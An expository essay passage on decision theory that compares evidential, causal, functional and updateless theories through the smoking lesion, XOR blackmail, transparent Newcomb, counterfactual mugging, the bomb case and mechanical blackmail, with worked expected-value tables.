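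But suppose that the foreign calculator has an entirely separate history. Rewiring a calculator in Paris to give a different answer won't change what the foreign one displays, so on this test neither depends on the other. The same goes for the calculators built by humans and aliens. The test also implies that independently designed twins should defect against each other, as Barnett's theory does. The test gives clear answers because it follows the physical effects of changing a program, so anyone who adopts it gives up the one kind of dependence that a causal theory could not already represent.

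## Correlation without dependence: the smoking lesion and the XOR letter

An EDT agent one-boxes even when the predictor only reads her genes, because one-boxing is evidence that she has the genes that lead the predictor to fill the opaque box. Critics of EDT have looked for cases where this reasoning is plainly foolish. The best known is the smoking lesion, which involves no predictor.

### The smoking lesion

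Brian Skyrms described the smoking lesion problem in 1980. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she can't observe whether she has the lesion.

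Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If she conditions on her act, then:

EU(smoking) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EU(refraining) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of a two-boxing disposition and cancer in place of an empty box. An EDT agent therefore doesn't smoke. If she instead treats her act as an intervention, her chance of having the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking is $1,000 better.

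Almost everyone thinks the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, which gave causal theorists an argument against one-boxing. In both this problem and Newcomb's, something the agent can't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't both one-box and smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first makes her one-box and takes effect before the predictor studies her. The second stops her smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first and refuse the second, so the problems differ in a way that matters to her. But a causal theorist can reply that the first commitment helps only because it comes before the forecast.

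FDT separates the problems without relying on timing, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion doesn't. The lesion is harder to model because it changes the agent's preferences, which are an input to that function. Yudkowsky and Soares give her one of two sets of preferences. She values smoking at $1,000 with the lesion and at −$1 without it, but she can't tell which set she has. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. The function that runs on the first set of preferences controls her act only if she has the lesion. If it outputs "smoke", p stays the same and her expected gain is p × $1,000, so she smokes.

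### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists think that EDT also tells her to smoke, once we describe her properly. Schwarz sets out their argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a chapter by Ahmed. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which philosophers call a "tickle", and she can feel whether she has it. If she does, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Suppose that exactly the people with the lesion feel the craving. Given that she feels it, her chance of cancer is 99% whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000.

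The defence is mainly the work of the philosopher Ellery Eells. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives correct advice to anyone who keeps track of her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates. He thought that keeping track of them would also make an EDT agent two-box, because the prediction is based on beliefs and desires she can detect. An evidentialist who wants the million therefore can't use the defence in every case.

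It needs two assumptions, and Schwarz examines both. One is that the lesion works through a desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replied, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion.

He is more doubtful that a rational agent must know her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose the best act given her beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to say what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would discover the desire by deliberating, since she becomes confident that she will smoke as she decides to. But if she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. If she is certain, she has already made up her mind and can no longer condition on refraining.

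Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. They agree with Eells that an agent who doesn't know what she likes is contrived. They also point out that the case gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If the people around her follow EDT too, none of them smokes, so smoking isn't correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be real, the people around her must decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do.

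Schwarz has a version that avoids the second problem. A gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else likes smoking slightly at most. Carriers who follow EDT would smoke, so the correlation survives in a population of EDT agents. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know it. She strongly prefers to avoid cancer, and refraining would be excellent news about her genes, so EDT tells her to give up a small pleasure for nothing. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, and it still needs an agent who can't tell whether she has an overwhelming desire.

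### A letter from an honest predictor

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a case without hidden desires. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

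- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. (The name is slightly misleading. The predictor threatens nothing, and no policy of refusing can keep the termites away, as it might deter an ordinary blackmailer.)

Once the letter has arrived, a homeowner who follows EDT pays. Conditional on paying, she is certain that the house is clean and that she loses $1,000, whereas conditional on refusing, she is certain that it has termites and that she loses $1,000,000.

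If she intervenes on her act, her probability of termites is some number t whatever she does:

loss from paying = t × $1,000,000 + $1,000

loss from refusing = t × $1,000,000

Paying is $1,000 worse for every t, so a CDT agent refuses.

She can also compare the two policies before any letter arrives. Suppose that 1% of houses like hers have termites:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
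|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Policy of refusing | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers lose $990 more on average than refusers. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges payers the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which would make their average loss $11,000 but leave the ranking the same.) Payers get a letter 99% of the time, and it is always good news (no termites), whereas refusers get one 1% of the time, and it is always bad news (termites).

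In the more extreme original version, the agent is a computer program that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code asks it for $100 million. A program that refuses has an expected loss of $600,000, all from the scandal, while one that pays has an expected loss of $100.2 million.

### Two causes of one letter

In the smoking lesion, one cause has two effects, as with the barometer and the storm. The letter reverses this. Whether it arrives depends on the state of the house and on the homeowner's policy, so it is a common effect of both. Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, lecture notes on the problem, draws this part of the network as two arrows that meet:

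termites → letter ← policy

Two independent causes can be correlated among the cases where their common effect occurs. Suppose a bell rings exactly when two fair coins land differently. One coin by itself gives no information about the other, but anyone who has heard the bell can work out the second coin from the first.

The letter has the same effect on termites and paying. Melas Kyriazi lets a fair coin decide the agent's policy. With that assumption and a 1% rate of termites, 10,000 homeowners would divide like this:

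| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 50, no letter | 4,950, all get the letter |
| Would refuse | 50, all get the letter | 4,950, no letter |

Among both payers and refusers, 1% have termites. Among the 5,000 people who get the letter, none of the payers have termites and all of the refusers do. This correlation comes from how the recipients are selected. Recipients are no more likely to have termites than this population as a whole, since 50 of the 5,000 have them, or 1%.

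If a homeowner in the bottom row moved to the top row, her house would stay in the same column. She would change only whether she gets a letter.

### What would have happened if she had paid

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents imagine different results from paying. Suppose a homeowner gets the letter, refuses, finds termites, and then asks what would have happened if she had paid.

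On the causal account, if she had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still have been there, and she would have lost $1,001,000. The predictor would have been wrong, although it never errs. On FDT's account, if she had paid, the function that the predictor modelled would have had a different output, so the predictor would not have written to her, but she would still have had termites.

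An agent who conditions on her act before inspecting the house evaluates paying in a third way. She holds the letter and the forecast's accuracy fixed, and infers that if she pays, the house has no termites.

| How she supposes that she pays | Letter arrives | Termites | Forecast is right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the act | yes | yes | no | $1,001,000 |
| Intervening on the decision function | no | yes | yes | $1,000,000 |
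| Conditioning on the act | yes | no | yes | $1,000 |

Suppose the house does have termites. If she paid, only two of these three things could be true: the letter arrives, the house has termites, and the forecast is right. Each method gives up a different one. Giving up the termites is the strangest, because neither her act nor the predictor's affects them.

The middle row shows that FDT's reason for refusing is odd. Being a payer costs nothing extra in a house with termites. The extra cost comes from clean houses, where payers get a letter and lose $1,000. An FDT agent holding the letter still gives clean houses a weight of 99%, because she doesn't condition on the letter. So she calculates that refusing is $990 better than paying, while a CDT agent calculates that it is $1,000 better.

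### Evidentialist replies

The tickle defence doesn't seem to help here. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. The predictor responds to what she will do and never errs, so nothing she could notice about herself beforehand would stop her act from being evidence about the forecast while leaving both options open. If a fallible predictor merely read a disposition that she could also detect, then once she knew her disposition, she would learn nothing more about the forecast or the termites from her act, and EDT would let her keep the money.

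An EDT agent will also refuse if she is certain that she will, because she can't condition on paying. But then someone has to work out the right answer first and make her certain of it. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Joyce, think that a theory that needs this help can't be the correct account of rational choice. Near certainty isn't enough, because even if she gives paying a probability of one in a million, the house is clean in every case where she has the letter and pays.

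She could instead accept the verdict. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they point out how much richer they are. But this comparison leaves out people who would pay but have termites, because they never get a letter. An EDT agent deciding before the mail arrives counts them and would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, even though she would pay the $1,000 if she decided after the letter came.

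### Paying for better news

With Newcomb's problem in mind, David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and compared its followers to the ostrich, which hides from what it doesn't want to see. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the charge is right but the example is poor, because an FDT agent also one-boxes, without managing the news. They think XOR blackmail is a better example, and they offer another that needs no exotic predictor.

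Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will torture John if it lands tails and release him unharmed if it lands heads. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He has just seen a red light.

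Nothing he does can change the coin. But if he is someone who pays, the light he sees may be red only because he rigged it earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. To calculate how much weaker, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one of the two flashes bright and the other dim. This keeps him from having exactly the same experience twice, which matters because philosophers disagree about how to update on an experience that may repeat. (On one minority view, without this addition, paying would leave his probability of torture unchanged.)

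Suppose there are 2,000 prisoners like John, half with each result of the coin, and consider those who see a dim red light:

| | Coin landed tails | Coin landed heads | Share facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who never pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Prisoners who always pay | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

So John's probability of torture is 3.3 percentage points lower if he conditions on paying. He pays at most $2 in all, so an EDT agent in his position would pay if avoiding torture were worth more than about $61 to him. CDT and FDT agents keep their money because neither the act nor the decision function influences the coin.

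One-boxers like to argue that followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein turn this argument against EDT. In the cell, the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, 1,000 out of 2,000, and payers also lose the money they pay. The only thing paying gets them is more red lights, each of which is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming.

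The tickle defence fails again, because what counts is whether John pays, whatever he feels beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that requiring agents to choose a ratifiable option would probably change EDT's verdict, but they doubt the requirement, partly because it sometimes rules out every option. Ahmed has replied to the ostrich charge in general by distinguishing several things it could mean. He thinks a theory deserves the charge if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but say John's payment is a mistake whatever one calls it.

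EDT agents sometimes have a better reason than John's to avoid information. Suppose someone will tell the agent what is in Newcomb's opaque box unless she pays $1. She knows that she would two-box if she were told, so the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Paying the $1 keeps her from two-boxing later, whereas John has no later choice of that kind to guard against.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

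Yudkowsky and Soares blame conditioning on the act, because it keeps every correlation between the act and the world, including those with no mechanism that would preserve them if the agent chose differently. But an equally good diagnosis is that the homeowner pays only because she updates on the letter and then conditions on her act. If she intervenes on her act after updating, she refuses. If she conditions on a policy before updating, her expected loss is $10,990 with a policy of paying and $10,000 with a policy of refusing, so she again refuses. Some evidentialists prefer this second repair, an "updateless" version of their theory.

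John's case doesn't show which diagnosis is right either. Before he sees any light, his chance of torture is 50% whether he conditions on a policy of paying or of refusing. A policy of paying would cost him $1.09 on average and gain him nothing, so an updateless evidentialist keeps the money.

A better test would give the agent no observation to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one in which the agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will decide on the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so an agent who conditions on her action decides on the $1, as she believed she would.

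This problem arises only if she has a very peculiar belief. Conditioning favours the $1 only if her probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, is above about 9.9%. If rays strike one time in a million, she must think her chance of deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. An evidentialist can also treat her options as decisions, as Ahmed did in reply to van Fraassen. Deciding on the $100 is no evidence of a ray, so she decides on it, as long as she gives that decision a nonzero probability.

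Schwarz's version of the smoking case is harder to explain away. The agent has made no observation that she could ignore, and even deciding to refrain is evidence that she lacks the gene. An evidentialist could go further and have her evaluate a rule that assigns an act to each set of desires she might have. Carriers and non-carriers could follow the same rule, so following it need not be evidence about the gene, and she would smoke. But she would then be ignoring what her desires reveal about her as well as what she has observed. That is much closer to FDT's model of the lesion than to the theory Eells was defending.

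## Choosing after seeing what was predicted

Choosing a policy without updating on the letter would save the homeowner $1,000. In other problems, an agent who follows the same approach hands over money she could safely keep.

### A ride out of the desert

One of these problems comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this agreement, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once she has reached the city?

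A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying can no longer get her anything. An EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. But if she can foresee this while she is still in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably catch the lie and leave her there. (The driver detects dishonesty, which is slightly different from predicting what the agent will do. Someone who sincerely promised to pay and then unexpectedly changed her mind would get a free ride.)

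The other problem is a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher published in 2006, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full. CDT recommends taking both, as it did when box B was opaque. EDT now recommends the same, because the agent's choice can't be evidence about contents she can already see. FDT recommends taking only box B.

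The two problems have the same structure. If we add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes, which doesn't affect how they compare, the amounts match exactly:

| In the desert | With transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the ride and pays | Box B is full and she takes only that box | $1,000,000 |
| She gets the ride and keeps her money | Box B is full and she takes both boxes | $1,001,000 |
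| The driver leaves her | Box B is empty and she takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the visible money makes two-boxing vivid, while the thought of dying in the desert makes paying vivid. Cheating someone who saved your life also seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But someone who cares about keeping her word has a reason to pay the driver that doesn't apply to the boxes, and the dollar amounts don't include it.

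### What the full box tells an FDT agent

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and that the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. Her two policies for a full box are then worth:

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%. This is easy to accept before the agent has looked. More surprisingly, an agent following FDT uses the same figures even while she is looking at the million.

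An FDT agent's model contains two variables for the output of her decision function, one for when she sees a full box and one for when she sees an empty box. The forecast depends on the first variable and determines which box she sees, and therefore which output controls her act. A CDT or EDT agent who sees the million conditions on it and discards every scenario in which box B is empty. An FDT agent keeps those scenarios and uses the million only to identify which variable to intervene on. She takes one box because, when she sets the output for a full box to two-boxing, the predictor in the resulting hypothetical has probably foreseen this and left box B empty.

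Yudkowsky and Soares write the quantity she maximises as

E(V | do(F(full) = a), OBS = full)

where F(full) is the output for a full box. The last term must be a slip, since it conditions on the box being full. With that term, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, and FDT would recommend two-boxing like the other theories. Their calculation includes the cases in which the box is empty, and their general formula for FDT has no such term.

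Schwarz objects that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. FDT therefore can't be evaluating what would happen if she performed the act, since trivially she would then perform it. He thinks FDT's defenders should say instead that she supposes that FDT has a particular output. This would make the theory clearer, but it wouldn't explain why an agent who can see the million should care about scenarios without it.

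### Six theories on one graph

FDT differs from CDT both in where it intervenes and in how it handles observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences using mechanised causal graphs, which give each variable an extra parent called its mechanism. The mechanism's value determines the variable's probability distribution given its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule, which is the same as her policy when she has only one decision to make.

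In Newcomb's problem, the graph contains this chain:

act ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction

The act and the prediction together determine the payoff. The decision rule replaces the "disposition" in earlier graphs. With transparent boxes, there is also an arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses.

On this graph, an EDT agent's act is evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction, until she sees the prediction. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule without conditioning on the prediction she saw, so the intervention affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

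MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by two features. An evidential theory conditions, a causal theory intervenes in a physical graph, and a functional theory intervenes in a logical one, the two readings that gave different advice about the twin. Each of these can be updateful, which means that it evaluates acts given the observation, or updateless, which means that it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on the observation. (Wei Dai proposed the updateless approach in 2009.) This gives six theories:

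| Theory | How it calculates expected utility | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the act and the observation | one box | two boxes | cooperates |
| CDT | intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | two boxes | two boxes | defects |
| Updateful FDT | as CDT, but in a logical graph | one box | two boxes | cooperates |
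| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | one box | one box | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | intervenes on the rule | one box | one box | defects |
| FDT | intervenes on the rule in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperates |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, all three updateless theories take only one box, and all three updateful theories take both. Updatelessness therefore explains why FDT one-boxes here, and an updateless CDT agent could do the same without accepting any dependence on mathematical functions. Updatelessness makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because there is nothing to observe before choosing. Among the theories that intervene, the choice there depends on whether the theory uses the logical graph, so CDT defects even when updateless and FDT cooperates even when updateful.

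An agent who evaluated rules but still conditioned on the full box would take both boxes, so the updateless theories need to evaluate rules and also stop conditioning on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which evaluating rules makes a difference if the agent still conditions on her observations.

Updateful FDT seems to be new. In its graph, the arrow between the decision rule and the act is reversed to run from the act to the rule, so choosing an act determines what the rule was. It agrees with EDT on the table's three problems, but MacDermott and colleagues think the two would disagree about the XOR letter. Updateless CDT is easier to apply than either version of FDT, because the randomised experiment that reveals a CDT agent's graph also works when decision rules replace acts.

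The table simplifies FDT a little. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent chooses only its output for the current observation, whereas MacDermott and colleagues treat an FDT agent as choosing a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer choosing whole policies too, but say that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which they discuss.

### What the predictor has to predict

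In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box. Suppose the agent's rule is to take one box if the million is absent and both if it is present. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, she fills the box and the agent takes both. If she predicts two-boxing, she leaves it empty and the agent takes one. Either prediction is wrong, so no predictor can be accurate about this agent.

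The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by ruling out policies like this one. Drescher's version avoids it by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the forecast was correct because it was only about what the agent would do if the box were full.

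MacDermott and colleagues generalise this solution. An accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, and her response to one particular observation is part of that rule. If the prediction depended on her act instead, and her act depended on seeing the prediction, the graph would contain a loop. Removing causation wouldn't help, because the contrary agent is also a counterexample to the purely statistical claim that the forecast matches the act 99% of the time.

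### Paying for a prize that can no longer come

One-boxers who see the million can still say that they did well, because they give up $1,000 but receive $1,000,000, and almost everyone who sees the million is a one-boxer. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which the agent can't say this. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails.

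Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when paying costs $100 and gains her nothing. Nesov stipulates that she will never meet Omega again. He also asks readers to suppose that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so that they can't imagine another version of her collecting the prize. Had she known in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. As it is, only her own reasoning can make her pay.

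Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse. By FDT's formula, she should pay, since her decision function's output for tails affects what she would get on heads, and she still gives heads a probability of one half. She can't defend paying by saying that she probably wouldn't be facing the request if she were a refuser, because Omega asks payers and refusers equally often. Everyone it asks has already missed the $10,000, so her only reason to pay is the value the policy had before the toss.

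Paying looks better in a symmetric version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who pays on both results always ends up $9,900 ahead, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But paying on one result earns the reward only if the coin lands the other way. An agent who has seen the coin and treats her response to the other result as fixed therefore still has no reason to pay.

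A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent is about to meet one of the two, and it will be No-mega with probability p. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. If Omega then appears, an agent who updates rules out No-mega, but an updateless agent still uses the old value of p. Her decision can therefore depend on what she once believed about predictors who turn out not to be there, so she has to know which of her earlier beliefs to use.

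### Precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with a visible million partly by appealing to precommitment. Before the prediction, a CDT or EDT agent would pay up to $979,010, on the figures above, to bind herself to leave the $1,000. They argue that if binding herself is rational, then so is predictably behaving as if she were bound. An FDT agent does what she would have committed to, without the foresight that binding takes or the money it may cost. Barnett's policy-based causal theory also does not condition on certain observations. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but considers it a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

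A causal theorist can accept the first step and reject the second, since here too only a commitment made before the forecast affects the predictor. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that it is rational to plan one thing and later do another. Yudkowsky and Soares find this hard to reconcile with a theory of rational choice, since by CDT's own standard, its followers should then stop using it in future problems.

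In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to explain the apparent conflict with global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. On this view, the best disposition for a hitchhiker may be to pay, even though the best act in the city is to keep the money. Paying is then an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. This view is consistent and preserves most of what people find attractive about paying. But it gives the woman at the cash machine two verdicts, and the one about what to do now is still to keep the money.

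Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, since she could always ignore it. Yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B, just as she would pay $1 not to be told what is in an opaque box B. The blindfold helps only if the predictor takes it into account. A predictor who considers only what she would do on seeing a full box would leave the box empty anyway. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because seeing the million doesn't change her choice.

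Information normally can't hurt an agent because it affects only the agent's own choice. Here, the predictor also responds to what the agent would do with the information. An evidentialist can therefore say that the economists' principle was never meant for such cases, and that buying the blindfold is a sensible precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares think that both arguments are persuasive because FDT agents end up with more money.

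### A bomb in plain sight

With transparent boxes, FDT recommends that the agent give up $1,000 and leave with a million. MacAskill constructed a case in which the same reasoning leads her to choose death. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that no one will ever predict her choices again.

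Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her function output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have output Left too, and there would be no bomb. If death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴, or $10⁻¹⁸, compared with almost exactly $100 for a policy of taking Right. Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

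MacAskill thinks no plausible theory can give this advice. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who knows the state of the world and the utility of each option should choose the option with the most utility. She then needs neither expected utility nor a theory of counterfactuals. MacAskill says a similar principle for near certainty would also rule out taking Left, in reply to the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of what is in a box.

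Abram Demski replies that the agent is certain only because she has already seen how a gamble turned out. Taking Left is like a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the agent's favour, and the agent who sees the bomb is the one who lost. The odds are part of the problem, so he thinks a theory should use them. He compares this to a game with several stages, where the strategy with the highest expected payoff at the start may require a bad move at a stage the player is very unlikely to reach by following it. Unlike FDT, CDT also requires each move to be the best one from the stage the player has reached.

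*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that the prediction and the agent's choice both depend on her decision procedure. If so, someone who would take Left will almost certainly never see the bomb, which explains why Left is the better policy. MacAskill can accept all of this, because his question is about someone who does see the bomb and knows that taking Left will kill her.

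He also challenges the idea of judging choices by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose she used to think she would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, avocado was the better choice, yet she should obviously eat the hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent would eat it, because by those same probabilities, the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like was already better than always choosing avocado. In ordinary problems, updateless agents use evidence just as other agents do. They act differently only when the outcome depends on how they would respond to other observations.

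Another commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the case doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left for free, so a real agent who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare errors. The real agent's response to the bomb then had no influence on the prediction, and under FDT she should take Right. The objection to FDT therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

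In that case, as with the simulating predictor in Newcomb's problem, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, her choice matters only if she is real, and then Left kills her, so she should take Right. The commenter thinks that an updateless theory can't give this answer, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". He considers this a problem for applying such theories to people, who are plausibly selfish in this way. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. He answered that she hadn't made any such commitment.

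Left may also seem so absurd partly because the stated error rate is hard to believe. Anyone who found the bomb and the note would suspect that she had been misinformed about the predictor. An FDT agent can include this suspicion in the probabilities she assigns before seeing the bomb. Let r be the probability that the bomb would be in Left whatever her decision function output. A policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb then costs about r × $1,000,000, while a policy of taking Right still costs about $100. If r is even 1 in 5,000, the Left policy costs about $200, so FDT recommends paying the $100. MacAskill's example rules out this doubt by stipulation, and there FDT still recommends taking the bomb.

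## Blackmail by a predictor

FDT's advice about the bomb changes if the agent doubts the predictor even slightly. Blackmail raises the same issue in a more familiar setting, since a blackmailer tries to pick victims who will pay and sometimes picks the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares take an example called mechanical blackmail from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer knows a secret that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish the secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay on receiving the program's letter.

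The victim has now received the letter. Unlike the XOR letter, it contains a real threat, because refusing will cause the damage. CDT and EDT agents therefore both compare a $1,000 cost of paying with a $1,000,000 cost of refusing, and both pay. A blackmailer who foresees this knows she can safely threaten them.

An FDT agent compares the outputs her decision function could give in response to the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that too and sends no letter. So she refuses, even after receiving the letter. Before the prediction, a CDT or EDT agent would pay to bind herself to refuse.

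If the blackmailer never errs, everyone who receives the letter will pay, so this situation can't arise. A commenter on Schwarz's essay pointed out that an FDT agent who received such a letter could be certain that she was about to stop following FDT. The choice is real only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

### How many mistakes are too many

The mistake that matters is a false positive, in which the blackmailer predicts payment from someone who would refuse. Let f be the probability of this, d the sum she demands and D the damage she threatens. Suppose also that she never overlooks anyone who would pay. The expected losses are then:

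policy of paying: d

policy of refusing: f × D

Refusing is the better policy when f is below d/D, the demand divided by the damage. Here that is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pay |

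Yudkowsky and Soares use the case with a 0.09% error rate to show that an FDT agent refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That figure can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, less than paying would. They presumably meant 0.11%.

The chance that a blackmailer takes an interest in her at all doesn't affect the threshold, because it would multiply both losses equally. The threshold does depend on how often the blackmailer overlooks people who would pay. If the blackmailer recognises only half of them, a policy of paying costs $500 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.05%.

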